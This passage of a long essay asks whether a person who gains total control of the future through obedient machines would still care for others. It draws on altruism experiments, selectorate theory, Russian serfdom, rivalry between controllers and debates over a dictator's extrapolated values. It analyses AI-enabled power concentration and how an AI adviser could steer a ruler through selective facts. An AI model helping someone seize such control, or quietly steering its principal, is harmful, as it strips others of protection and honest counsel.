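People who lack control have advantages over farmed hens. Nearly everyone values people more than hens, people can plead for themselves, and a controller whose machines do all the work gains nothing by working people to exhaustion. The danger they face is more like neglect or eviction than being kept in cages.

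### Future people and digital minds

Future people lack most of what draws sympathy in these experiments. Västfjäll's students saw a child's face and knew her name, and people are generally much more willing to help someone they can identify than a large number of people they can't. No one can identify a person who will be born in three hundred years. The kindness Christiano describes is limited to existing agents, so it doesn't cover that person either. A controller might still care about future people as her own descendants, or as part of a flourishing world, but she would also decide who those people will be.

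Digital minds, meaning computer programs with experiences or interests of their own, may never exist. If they do, the chimpanzee experiments suggest that people won't care about them equally just because they are intelligent. Most participants saved a person over a chimpanzee even though they accepted that the chimpanzee could think as well and suffer as much. Few people would be as sure that a program can suffer. There could also be trillions of copies of one program, and a controller whose concern grows slowly with the number of copies would care very little about each one.

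People might also sympathize with the wrong programs. If they respond to faces and voices, they may feel sorry for a talking cartoon that feels nothing and ignore a suffering program that only fills in spreadsheets.

Many of Caviola's participants thought that every being, not just humans, should put its own species first. By that principle, an AI in control of the future should put other AIs before people, and those who accept the principle could hardly call that unfair.

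Some people care much more widely. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, people who gave moral worth to a broader range of beings, including stigmatised groups and animals, were more likely to support helping others regardless of how near or familiar those others were. Two groups of unusually altruistic people scored higher on this breadth of concern than ordinary people. If someone like that controlled the future, digital minds would be much better off, but such people are unusual by definition.

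### Beings that count only if humans care about them

Yudkowsky's CEV would extrapolate only the wishes of humans. Animals, aliens and digital minds would affect the result only as far as extrapolated humans cared about them. Critics object that this is unjust. If only a quarter of the thinking, feeling members of a future society were human, and a machine ran that society on human values, the treatment of the other three quarters would depend on the humans' opinions of them.

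The Arbital article's reply is that extrapolated humans will include the others if that is a good idea. This works only if enough of those humans would come to care about the others, and critics worry that they wouldn't. Postponing the question until humanity is wiser has the same weakness, because humans alone would still be answering it.

Giving every creature's wishes direct weight also has problems. If half of the values shaping the future came from spiders, many animals might end up wrapped in silk and dissolving alive. Someone who cares about spiders and flies will want both to live well, but won't want spiders to control the future. This is a good reason to filter a spider's wishes through human judgment, but a much weaker reason to filter those of a digital mind whose wishes are as reasonable as a person's.

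The Arbital article also defends the filter as fair between humans. If one person cares about animals and her neighbour doesn't, she can use part of her own influence to protect them, and the neighbour doesn't have to contribute. But each person has only one share of influence, so the animals' safety competes with everything else that the people who care about them want.

When a machine extrapolates only one controller's values, all other people depend on that person's care, as animals depend on humanity's care under CEV. But here nobody else has any influence to use on their behalf. Someone who trusts extrapolated humanity to look after the hens can also trust the woman to look after the villagers, but he must again assume that she would care enough. The villagers, unlike the hens, can tell her what they want, but she could listen and still prefer to use the coast for something else.

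## How holding power affects care for others

Rulers have often treated the people under them badly. This may be because callous people are more likely to gain power, because power makes people callous, or because rulers have to treat people badly to keep their position. If past rulers were cruel because they had to be, the woman with the farms should be kinder than they were, since nobody can threaten her. But if callous people are more likely to gain power, she was probably callous before she owned any farms, and being safe won't make her kinder.

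### Who gains power

In Forethought's note, Tom Davidson argues that seizing power selects for people with bad values. He pictures a bell curve of how good people's values are, with a line marking how bad someone's values must be for them to seize power. Only people beyond the line end up in control, so their values are worse on average than everyone else's. He admits that this picture isn't quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on what they want for the long-term future. Someone could therefore have generous plans for the world but no scruples about how they get control of it.

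So selection for power may remove scruples more reliably than it removes kindness. If Adam Smith was right that conscience, more than sympathy, keeps people from sacrificing strangers, the kindness that remains may protect strangers less than we would expect.

Even a weak link between callousness and power could matter, because a controller would be such an extreme case. Suppose that kindness and the drive to seize power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of −0.3, and that the controller has the strongest drive of a million people. Her expected kindness would be lower than that of about 92 per cent of people. With a correlation of −0.1, it would be lower than that of about 68 per cent. (Correlations among ordinary people may not hold at such extremes, so these figures are only illustrations.)

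Psychopathy is only weakly linked to becoming a leader, at least among ordinary leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined studies of psychopathy and leadership. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and slightly less effective once they did. At a correlation of 0.07, a one-in-a-million leader would be more psychopathic than about 63 per cent of people. These findings may not apply to people who seize control of a country, which is very different from becoming a manager.

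In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) studied politicians instead. Experts rated autocrats as more narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than other leaders. But the experts knew how the autocrats had behaved in office, so their ratings may partly reflect how holding power changed these men, or what they did to keep it.

People who are likely to become powerful but haven't yet done so provide cleaner evidence of selection. In *The distributional preferences of an elite*, Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2015) tested 208 students at Yale Law School, which has trained many American politicians and judges. The students played a dictator game in which the amount the other person received for each dollar a student gave up varied from ten cents to ten dollars.

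Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* reports that more than 30 per cent of the Yale students kept nearly everything in every decision, compared with a little over 15 per cent of a diverse group of Americans. The students also favoured efficiency (making the total as large as possible) over equality by four to one, while the diverse group split about evenly. About a fifth of Andreoni and Miller's subjects also tried to make the total as large as possible. More than 90 per cent of the students said they were Democrats, yet they cared more about efficiency than the Republicans in the diverse group did.

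Berkeley undergraduates were about as selfish as the Yale students. Daniel Markovits, who worked on the study, called the result "an eliteness effect" in the Yale Daily News article *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*.

Later evidence from medical students partly supports him. In *Social preferences of future physicians* (Li, Dow and Kariv, 2017), each student made fifty choices about how to divide money between herself and a randomly chosen American, and one of those choices determined the actual payment. The medical students were less altruistic than the average American but more altruistic than the Yale students. However, those at the ten top-ranked medical schools were statistically indistinguishable from the Yale students.

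Career choices may further sort people by how they share with others. Li and colleagues found that students heading for higher-paying specialties were less altruistic than those heading for lower-paying ones. At Yale, students who favoured equality more often went to work for nonprofit organisations, while those who favoured efficiency more often went to companies. Some of the people who would share most evenly may therefore never seek positions that lead to control.

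These results are consistent with the claim that nearly everyone cares a little. Most of the Yale students gave something away, and those who kept nearly everything may still care, but too little for a dictator game to detect.

The preference for efficiency could be worse for others than the selfishness. Giving away a sack of grain doesn't change the total amount of grain, so a wish to maximise the total gives the woman no reason to share. In the allocation model, people with this preference have a γ below 1. At γ = 0.5, a woman who cared as much about everyone else combined as about herself would leave ten billion people a combined total of one ten-billionth of what she kept. They would fare much better if she counted welfare instead of dollars, because a hungry person benefits far more from a dollar than she does.

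### What power does to people

In the best-known experiment on this question, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A person who thinks about how they look to others draws an E that an onlooker can read. About 33 per cent of those who wrote about having power drew an E that looked backwards to an onlooker, compared with 12 per cent of those who wrote about being under someone's power.

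The result has not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in the same atlas of replications, lists one replication, from the Many Labs 3 project in 2016, which found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and online with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the expected direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, and both that figure and its inverse are far outside the interval.

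So we shouldn't put much weight on the original finding. Even if it were true, it would be weak evidence about how power affects care for others, because remembering a moment of power is a poor substitute for having it, and someone can fail to consider how others see things while still wishing them well.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. Some options increased the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

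This is better evidence that power makes people behave worse, though it doesn't show that the leaders stopped caring about their followers. Leaders with more options may just have more profitable ways to be selfish. Similarly, many people in List's dictator games took money once the rules allowed it. The woman has more followers and more options than any leader in a lab experiment, but she would gain much less from a few more dollars.

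Very rich people playing for small sums are closer to her in that respect. In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires*, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) had Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank play the dictator game with €100. They gave recipients with low incomes about 71 per cent on average, compared with 28 per cent in Engel's analysis of ordinary dictator games.

Rich people may have given so much because they barely miss €100. If a millionaire has a hundred times as much money as the recipient and γ is 1, the money is worth a hundred times as much to the recipient. The millionaire should then give away all of it if she gives the recipient's welfare more than a hundredth of the weight she gives her own. By this standard, giving 71 per cent isn't especially generous, and anyone who kept part of the money was probably following a rule about fair shares. The experiment suggests that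 wealth doesn't destroy the habit of giving, but we can't tell from it what these people would do with the rest of their fortunes.

Other studies of wealth and generosity have conflicting results. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes an experiment in which people of higher status gave more money but less of their time. Someone who controls a shared future and has machines to do her work could help people without spending much time on them, so her generosity with money matters more than her generosity with time.

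Losing money may also make people less generous. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv found that students who took part during a recession were more selfish than similar students at other times, and more willing to give up equality for efficiency. Students who faced losses in the laboratory reacted the same way. This gives some support to the hope that abundance would make a controller more generous. But the behavior of students who felt poorer for a while is weak evidence about someone who already has more than she can use and then gets everything else. Some optimists go further and expect secure power to improve a person's character over the centuries. Whether it would depends on what she would come to want after long reflection.

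### What rulers do to keep power

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explain much of how rulers behave without referring to their character. No ruler has ever governed alone, and in their theory each one depends on a *winning coalition*, the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy and only a few dozen generals and officials in a dictatorship. Its members come from the *selectorate*, everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler or could become a supporter.

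A ruler can reward the supporters who keep him in power with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone enjoys, or with private goods, such as cash and mansions, which only the supporters get. Suppose a water system costs $100 million and is worth $1,000 to each person in the country. If the ruler needs a hundred supporters, he can give each of them $1 million instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs ten million, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the water. The two rewards are worth the same to each supporter when he needs 100,000 of them. If he needs fewer, a ruler who wants to stay in office will leave the country without clean water, even if he has nothing against its people.

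Supporters are also easier to keep when many others could replace them. Suppose a general belongs to a coalition of 100 people, and 10 million people could take his place. A rival may promise him a seat in the next coalition, but once the rival has won, he can choose whomever he likes. If the rival chose at random, the general's chance of a seat would be one in 100,000. The general therefore stays loyal for less money, and the ruler can keep more for himself.

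Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his case helps separate the effect of a ruler's position from the effect of his character. He was equally callous in both places, but in Belgium, which had a parliament, he needed other people's consent. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. In the Congo, which he owned personally, his agents took hostages and mutilated people to make villages collect rubber.

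Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo, and forced labour was the cheapest way to get it, so his rule there doesn't show how he would have treated its people if he had wanted nothing from them. The theory does have an implication for a ruler who needs no supporters, if we extend it to a coalition of size zero.

As the coalition a ruler depends on shrinks, he spends less on everybody else, and he has more reason to frighten or kill anyone who might replace him, because his position is worth more. If he needs no coalition and has no possible rivals, both reasons for treating people badly disappear. He doesn't have to take food from farmers to pay generals, and he gains no safety by torturing critics. But he also doesn't need to provide clean water to keep anyone's support, and if machines do all the work, he doesn't need healthy taxpayers either.

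A ruler who needs no supporters can spend the world's entire output as he likes. The theory doesn't predict how he will spend it, because that depends on his values, as in the allocation model. The terrible record of dictators who needed a small group of supporters is therefore weak evidence about how he would rule. It is still good evidence about the years before his power is complete, and about any ruler who wrongly believes that someone is plotting against him.

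### When nobody is needed

Davidson similarly thinks a human controller might do less harm, because people with dark traits often do harm for gain, and someone who already rules the world amid great abundance has less to gain. But people who want wealth and power can also have practical reasons to be kind. In the online discussion of Forethought's note, one participant argued that past conquerors were sometimes nice because they needed other people. On this view, Hitler, who protected his inner circle, might have killed most of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with a machine.

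Another participant replied that most human desires, apart from physical ones, are about other people. A ruler may want love, respect or fear, which he can't get from an empty planet, and he might not accept imitations from machines. The first participant thought machines could become funnier, kinder and more interesting companions than any human. He also pointed out that making people cower is one way to get something from them.

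If the second participant is right, the ruler has a reason to keep some people around, but not ten billion, because a few thousand would give him all the admiration he could notice. We also can't infer from his need for company how well he would treat them, since a ruler who wants to be feared needs other people as much as one who wants to be loved.

The Highland Clearances show what can happen when a rich landowner no longer needs the people on her land. In the early nineteenth century, the Countess of Sutherland and her husband, members of one of the richest families in Britain, moved thousands of tenants out of the inland valleys of northern Scotland to make room for sheep. They sent many of the tenants to the coast to fish or work small plots. The couple spent a good deal of money on roads and harbours, and believed the changes would benefit everyone. Most of the tenants hated being moved,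 but their objections didn't stop the removals.

The couple still earned money from the sheep, so they had a selfish reason to move the tenants. But they already lived in great luxury, and that didn't make them willing to let the tenants stay. In the same discussion, the doubter argued that wants rarely run out, because people keep redefining what they need. Two hundred years ago, for example, nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity. He suggested that utility is roughly logarithmic in wealth, which is the γ = 1 case of the allocation model. In that case, a controller who cares only faintly about others shares almost nothing.

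### Russian serf owners

Late Russian serfdom is a test of how people with great power over others act when kindness would require them to give something up. By the 1850s, Russian nobles owned more than twenty million serfs. Serfs usually either worked their owner's fields, often three days a week, or paid a yearly rent. Owners could sell serfs, have them flogged, and send them to Siberia or the army. Serfs had almost no legal protection from their owners.

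Treating serfs better could be expensive. An owner who lived off his fields lost a third of the labour that produced his income if he asked for two days' work instead of three. More than three quarters of owners had fewer than a hundred male serfs, and many of them weren't rich by noble standards. By the end of the 1850s, nobles had mortgaged about two thirds of all serfs to the state. An owner who freed his serfs and gave them his land without payment would have ruined himself.

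From 1803, the law let Russian nobles free serfs with land by agreement, usually in return for payment. Over the next half-century, they freed little more than 1 per cent of male serfs this way. In the Baltic provinces, nobles freed all their serfs between 1816 and 1819 but kept the land, and many of the freed peasants went on working for them in return for the use of it. This form of generosity cost the owners least, and it left the peasants dependent on them.

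Owners also did things that look hard to explain by money. Steven Hoch studied the records of one large estate in *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986). Its serfs ate well by the standards of European peasants, but within two years in the 1820s the managers had about four fifths of the adult men flogged. Most of these floggings were for poor work, theft and similar offences, so they probably served the estate's profits. Cruelty for its own sake also occurred. In the previous century, a court found the noblewoman Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 serfs, after officials had ignored complaints about her for years. She was unusual, but nothing in the system prevented an owner from behaving as she did.

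Some of the richest owners still wanted more. The Sheremetevs owned more serfs than any other noble family, yet they were still heavily in debt in the 1850s. Count Nikolai Sheremetev had earlier freed and married one of his serfs, an opera singer named Praskovia. He paid for a hospital and almshouse in Moscow, which became her memorial. He cared about at least one serf and about the poor of Moscow, but he didn't free the great majority of his serfs.

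Serfs who paid rent to a distant magnate generally had more freedom than those who worked in a small owner's fields, but richer owners were not necessarily kinder. Estates where serfs paid rent were often in the north, where the soil was poor and an owner could make more money by letting serfs trade or work in towns. Some serfs also had more freedom because their owners ignored them. Peter Kolchin, in *Unfree Labor* (1987), finds that Russian nobles generally took less interest in their serfs' lives than American slave owners took in their slaves' lives, partly because so many nobles lived elsewhere.

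Serfdom also made society as a whole poorer. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, found that farming became more productive and peasants better fed after the state ended it in 1861. They think serfs had worked less hard because owners raised their demands whenever serfs produced more. Owners could always break a promise not to do this, so even those who would have gained from treating serfs better had no easy way to make such a promise credible.

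We would expect all this if most owners cared slightly about their serfs and greatly valued the income from them. Machines that could do the serfs' work would remove the main motive for exploiting people. But they would also remove the owner's reason for giving serfs land, which was to let them feed themselves and keep working for him.

### Rivalry between controllers

So far this section has assumed a controller with no rivals. If several people control machines and armies, each may have to spend resources on growth or defense, and giving any away makes her weaker. Some writers therefore expect competition to eliminate whatever small concern for others the controllers begin with.

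How quickly this happens depends on how much a controller gives away out of concern for others. Suppose rivals who reinvest everything grow by 30 per cent a year, and one controller gives away a fixed share of what she could have reinvested. The table shows how long it takes for the ratio of her holdings to her rivals' to fall to half of what it would have been if she had given nothing away.

| Part she gives away | Her yearly growth | Time until her relative position halves |
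|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 27% | about 30 years |
| One hundredth | 29.7% | about 300 years |
| One millionth | 29.99997% | about 3 million years |

Giving away a large share of one's resources therefore slows growth enough to be a severe competitive disadvantage, but giving away a tiny share is hardly a disadvantage at all. In an economy much larger than today's, a millionth of all resources could support everyone now alive. This seems a good answer to the claim that competition must remove even the smallest concern for others.

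However, rivals can also fight, and the outcome of a war may depend on a narrow advantage at one moment. A controller who fears this will find it hard to leave the villagers their coast if a rival might land there. In an arms race she also never has a surplus to give away, because another weapon might save her life. Defence becomes one of those projects that never lose value as they grow, so it takes all the gains from economic growth.

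Optimists answer that such a race will eventually end, because one side will win or all of them will reach an agreement. An agreement could also protect kindness. If every controller promised to set aside the same one per cent for other people, and each could check that the others kept the promise, none of them would fall behind. Even controllers who cared only slightly might agree to this, just as a rich citizen who gives nothing on her own may support a tax for the poor.

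A patient controller might also invest everything now and plan to be generous once she is safe. If she can keep to this plan, her resources grow as quickly as those of her most selfish rival, and competition never removes her concern for others. But people need to eat while the competition lasts, so her generosity might reach only those born after it ends.

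## Whether reflection would strengthen care for others

A controller whom nobody can threaten has time to think, and optimists expect the thinking to make her kinder. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. She has no rivals left, so she stops fearing people and no longer needs to frighten them.
2. Machines can tell her the truth about anything she asks, so she gives up the false beliefs behind her hatreds.
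3. Fear and hatred were the main things working against her goodwill, so what remains is mild goodwill towards nearly everyone.
4. Helping people barely reduces what she has, so mild goodwill is enough to make her act.

Suppose the woman with the farms feels goodwill towards a neighbouring people (+1), but also fear of them (−2) and anger about a massacre she thinks they committed (−3). The total is −4, so they are in danger. Her fear goes once she is safe, and her anger goes once she learns that somebody else committed the massacre, which leaves a total of +1.

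The total ends up positive because all of her hostility, but none of her goodwill, depended on danger or error. If she also has a dislike of −2 for these people that depends on neither, she ends up at −1 however long she thinks. Goodwill can also depend on errors. She may feed the poor because she thinks God commands it, or because she thinks they love her for it. If those beliefs are wrong, accurate information might end her charity as it ended her anger.

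### The optimists in 2026

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka claims only that the traits that make someone a bad dictator don't make them so bad at reflecting that we would do better with the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal. He doesn't claim that every mind would discover the same moral truths if it became wise enough. He expects most animals and most AI systems to end up with values very different from ours, and allows that people's values might diverge too.

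Habryka's evidence is mostly that dictators are ordinary in most respects. Putin has friends and almost certainly people he loves, he presumably wants his country to prosper, and he probably finds the same things beautiful as other people do. Habryka places him at about the 90th percentile for evil, because he thinks the climb to power selects mainly for competence. Habryka also thinks that almost nobody with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief that mattered for the future, since true beliefs are so useful. He is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin, after reflecting, would not fill the universe with people to terrorise.

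A bolder view in the same debate is that secure power improves people. Past rulers feared that they and their families would be killed if they lost their position, and the people around them lied to them. In 1959, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries within a year. He met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock. Production then collapsed, and he killed himself. An honest and extremely capable machine could have warned Khrushchev at the start.

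On this view, the controller will hear people call her a tyrant and a fool, and she will eventually ask her machine whether any of it is true. She could order it to flatter her, but she would remember giving the order, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Her grudges would fade over centuries. She would probably come to let people live as they like and use most of her resources for their welfare, while keeping a great deal for her own projects. One defender of this view puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to gain such power, but admits that the estimate is very uncertain.

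The argument is right that frightened, misinformed rulers tell us little about how a secure, well-informed ruler would behave. But that leaves very little evidence, because nobody has ever been in her position. The nearest comparison may be people in rich countries who have no reason to fear hunger or violence. Many of them are still anxious, mostly about what other people think of them. A controller who is safe from assassins could still crave admiration, and she would be able to reshape a whole culture until people admired her.

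### A ruler who never reflects

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Habryka, raised the possibility that even a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would very likely never reconsider anything important, though Stein-Perlman had no strong view on this. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler might ignore a machine that told him something strange, contradicted his convictions, or implied he was a bad man.

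Habryka finds this hard to imagine. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, he probably doesn't want to die, and he would have centuries to improve himself as slowly as he liked. Habryka thinks Putin would have to make an effort to stay the same for that long. But a ruler can become far more intelligent and better informed without examining what he wants. He might learn all of physics and medicine, for example, and use them to build larger palaces and live longer.

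More time doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that each year the woman has a 1 per cent chance of starting to reflect seriously and a 2 per cent chance of doing something that permanently prevents it, such as having her machines remove her capacity for guilt. One of these will almost certainly happen within a few centuries, but the chance that reflection comes first is only about one in three, even if she lives for a million years.

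Comfort could make the second kind of event more likely. A three-year-old controller who never met a difficulty unless he asked for one would probably not grow into a considerate man, because children learn consideration partly from parents who refuse them things and playmates who hit back. An adult has already learned some of this, but most adults who change their moral views still do so because something has gone wrong in their lives. One reply to Habryka makes a similar point about narcissists, who find honest reflection painful and so might seek ever more extravagant admiration while believing that they were growing wiser.

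A ruler could also reflect sincerely and decide that he was right all along. Ruthenis's selfish ruler, with his small private court, makes no factual mistake that a wise adviser could correct. The same is true of a ruler who is indifferent to some group of people. Habryka answered the worry about indifference by saying that someone who doesn't care about a kind of being has no reason to create any, so there wouldn't be any to suffer. This doesn't help the villagers on the coast, who are afraid of a future with none of them in it.

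Habryka accepts part of this. He is describing a ruler whose powerful AI is mostly on his side and keeps him from stupid mistakes, and he thinks most of the ways Putin might actually gain such power would go much worse. Even in the good case, reflection may come too late for people alive today, though not for those in the distant future. If the woman becomes kind after three hundred years of thought, the villagers will have lived and died under her before she changed.

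### Fixing values in place

A ruler may also decide to prevent his values from changing, by altering his own mind or by giving his machines instructions that he can't later withdraw. This makes sense given what he wants now. If he wants his nation to rule forever, a future self who no longer cares about the nation is a threat to that goal. A devout person might do the same for fear of losing her faith.

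Optimists think few people would lock in their values, because doing so means giving up freedom and resembles a five-year-old deciding once and for all what to be when he grows up. That seems right about most people today, who rarely think of their future selves as enemies. But people have never had a reliable way to lock in their values, so it is hard to tell how many would use one. Religious vows and trusts that bind a family's heirs suggest that the wish to do so is fairly common.

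Kind people might also want to keep their values from changing. Suppose the woman has her machines check on her every ten years. If they find that she has started to build torture chambers, they must restore her mind to its present state and show her what she did. This could protect the villagers from great harm. But a kind Roman who took the same precaution in AD 100 might have preserved his belief in slavery along with his kindness, since he wouldn't have known which of his convictions were mistaken.

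With enough power, a ruler can also keep a false belief by changing the world to match it. Habryka expects a fanatic to lose his religion once he learns the facts, but another participant in the debate pointed out that a ruler with nearly divine powers could give himself the experience of any miracle his religion requires. Similarly, a ruler who has contempt for a minority because he thinks it is ignorant and criminal can close its schools and bar its members from honest work, and a generation later, accurate information from his machines may support his belief.

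### Why the order of changes matters

Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) tells a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still be almost as peaceful as before, so he accepts. Each pill makes him mind murder slightly less, so he finds the next offer slightly more attractive. If each pill removes 1 per cent of his remaining reluctance, he has 37 per cent of the original amount after a hundred pills and less than 1 per cent after five hundred.

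Every version of Gandhi chooses sensibly by his own standards, but the original would have been horrified by the result. The woman with the farms might likewise ask to be a little more decisive, then a little less upset by letters of complaint, then to sleep better after hard decisions. Anyone with her responsibilities might want these changes, but after enough of them she could evict the villagers without feeling troubled.

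Someone can drift in the same way by trying to be good. A person who wants to be more altruistic might extend her concern from people to animals, then to plants, and finally to rocks and rivers. Each step feels like the one before. She ends up giving a hillside the same weight as the family that wants to dig a well in it, and the family has to leave.

The order in which someone learns things can also affect where reflection leads. Suppose a ruler hates a minority because he thinks it ruined the economy. If he studies economics first, he learns that it didn't and loses his reason for hating it. If he first learns how easily people's values drift, he may make his hatred permanent as a precaution before he studies economics. Even if he has access to the same facts in both cases, the minority is safe only in the first.

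The order in which a person learns things may affect what he ends up wanting, even if he goes back and reinterprets what he learned earlier in the light of what he learned later. Order doesn't affect the beliefs of an ideal reasoner, because he updates on evidence by multiplying probabilities, and the result is the same in any order. But each change in what a person wants also alters the standard by which he judges the next change.

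Even complete knowledge may not settle what a person values. One reply to Habryka describes someone who loves the feeling of heat in her mouth and doesn't know that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. When she finds out, she might value high temperatures, spiciness, both or neither, and her earlier love of "heat" doesn't determine which. Loyalties can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the woman has always cared about "her people", then realises that the phrase combines ancestry, language and living on her land. The villagers live on her land but speak a different language, so how they fare depends on which of these she decides she meant.

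A participant in *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* had seen no convincing argument that there is a single, stable set of extrapolated values. Yudkowsky's original proposal allowed for this, because the machine would act only where the different possible results of extrapolation agreed. A ruler who simply lives for a very long time reaches only one of those results, and the villagers have to live with it, whatever it is.

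Several rules could guard against bad paths, but each has a drawback. The controller could refuse any change that her present self would object to if she saw where it led. This would have stopped Gandhi from becoming a murderer, but it would also prevent a racist from changing, since he objects now to the tolerant man he might become. If each version of a person only has to approve of the next, the racist can improve, but Gandhi can become a murderer.

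A more careful method is to try a change, restore the old self, and let that self read the record before deciding whether to adopt the change. Short trials would expose sudden disasters, but detecting slow drift would take long ones. Alexander suggests that Gandhi, after a few pills, could irrevocably commit himself to taking no more. All of these methods would help protect a controller's subjects only if the controller already wanted to stay kind.

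### Who chooses what she hears

The optimistic argument also depends on the controller having an honest adviser, but rulers have usually preferred people who agreed with them. A controller who can have any adviser she likes might choose one that never questions her.

Even an honest machine could sway her, because nobody can take in every fact and it must choose which ones to tell her. A hundred true stories about people who made sacrifices for strangers may lead her to care more about others, while a hundred about people who betrayed their friends may lead her to care less. She can't check whether the selection was fair without relying on another selection.

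An adviser can steer her just as much through the questions it asks. One adviser might point out whenever she contradicts herself, and gradually lead her towards a tidy moral theory. Another might tell her, perhaps correctly, that she would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. Both would be sincerely trying to help, but the villagers might live very differently depending on which one she used. If her reflection goes well because the adviser's designers made good choices, then the villagers' safety depends on the designers' values at least as much as on hers.

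### Whether reasoning widens concern

The best-known argument that reasoning leads people to care about more of the world comes from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks people began with concern for their relatives and for those who returned favours. But people who live in groups have to justify their actions to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. They have to give reasons others could accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than anyone else's in the group. Once they reason this way, they can see that their group is only one among many, and that "because it benefits my tribe" is no better a reason. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on for a short ride may have to go further than they intended.

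It explains well how an argument against cruelty to one's neighbours could become an argument against slavery. For people under a controller, its weak point is the first step, because the woman in control doesn't have to justify herself to anyone and so has no need to start reasoning this way.

Henry Sidgwick identified a related difficulty in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that other people's happiness must be equally good from that point of view. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, his position is not inconsistent, so this reply doesn't work. Consistency can lead someone who cares about one person to care about similar people, but it can't do this for someone who cares about nobody.

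Nearly everyone cares about someone (premise 1), so reflection could lead people to extend that care to others for the sake of consistency. But a person can also become consistent by caring less. A woman who feeds the villagers she knows, but not strangers on the opposite shore, might realise that she has no good reason to favour the villagers. She could then start feeding the strangers or stop feeding the villagers. Either would be consistent, and which she does depends on how strong her concern was and on what else she wants.

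The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people have a fixed core of goodwill for reflection to uncover. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, he says he asked people who fear that AI values will drift why they don't fear the same of human descendants. Most replied that niceness is built into human DNA, which changes slowly. Hanson thinks culture sets most of the values we admire, and he cites the Aztecs as an example of how foreign another culture's values can be. Values used to change slowly because everything did, but they have changed fast in the last century and a half.

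He seems more likely to be right about whom people care for than about whether they care for anyone. Toddlers help adults without reward, and players in all fifteen populations that Henrich and colleagues studied gave something away on average, though the amounts varied with local custom. This suggests that a controller who thought for centuries would probably still care about somebody. Whether she cared about strangers could depend on the culture around her, and after a few decades she would have created most of that culture herself.

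### Experiments on thinking and giving

If people were kind by instinct and became selfish when they stopped to think, long reflection would be bad for everyone without control of the future. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported evidence of this pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*. In one of their experiments, people in groups of four decided how much money to put into a common project. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who kept to the time limits, the people who had to decide quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more.

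The result didn't replicate. In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published a *Registered Replication Report* in which 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. About two thirds of the hurried group failed to decide in time. When the researchers left these people out, as the original analysis did, they found a difference of about 10 points, but this could be because people who decide quickly are different from people who don't. When they counted everyone, the difference was −0.4 points.

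*Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies of altruism, covering more than 12,000 subjects, and also found an average effect very close to zero. So there is little reason to think that a moment's thought makes people either meaner or kinder.

Giving people something specific to think about has more effect. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Singer's argument that someone who would rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond should also help distant children in poverty. People who read the argument gave more to charity than people who didn't, and it raised donations about as much as a photograph of a child in need.

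The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later held a contest for the most persuasive argument for giving. Participants had a chance of winning $10 and said how much of it they would donate. On average they offered about $2.60 after reading an unrelated text, and about $4 after reading the winning entry, by Lindauer and Singer. Lindauer and Singer explained that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They concluded that a stranger's child must matter more than a thousandth as much as one's own.

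This argument is about how much weight a person's values give to others, and it relies on concern the reader already has. Someone who gives a stranger's child a millionth of the weight she gives her own child could follow every step, reject the conclusion, and keep her money without contradicting herself.

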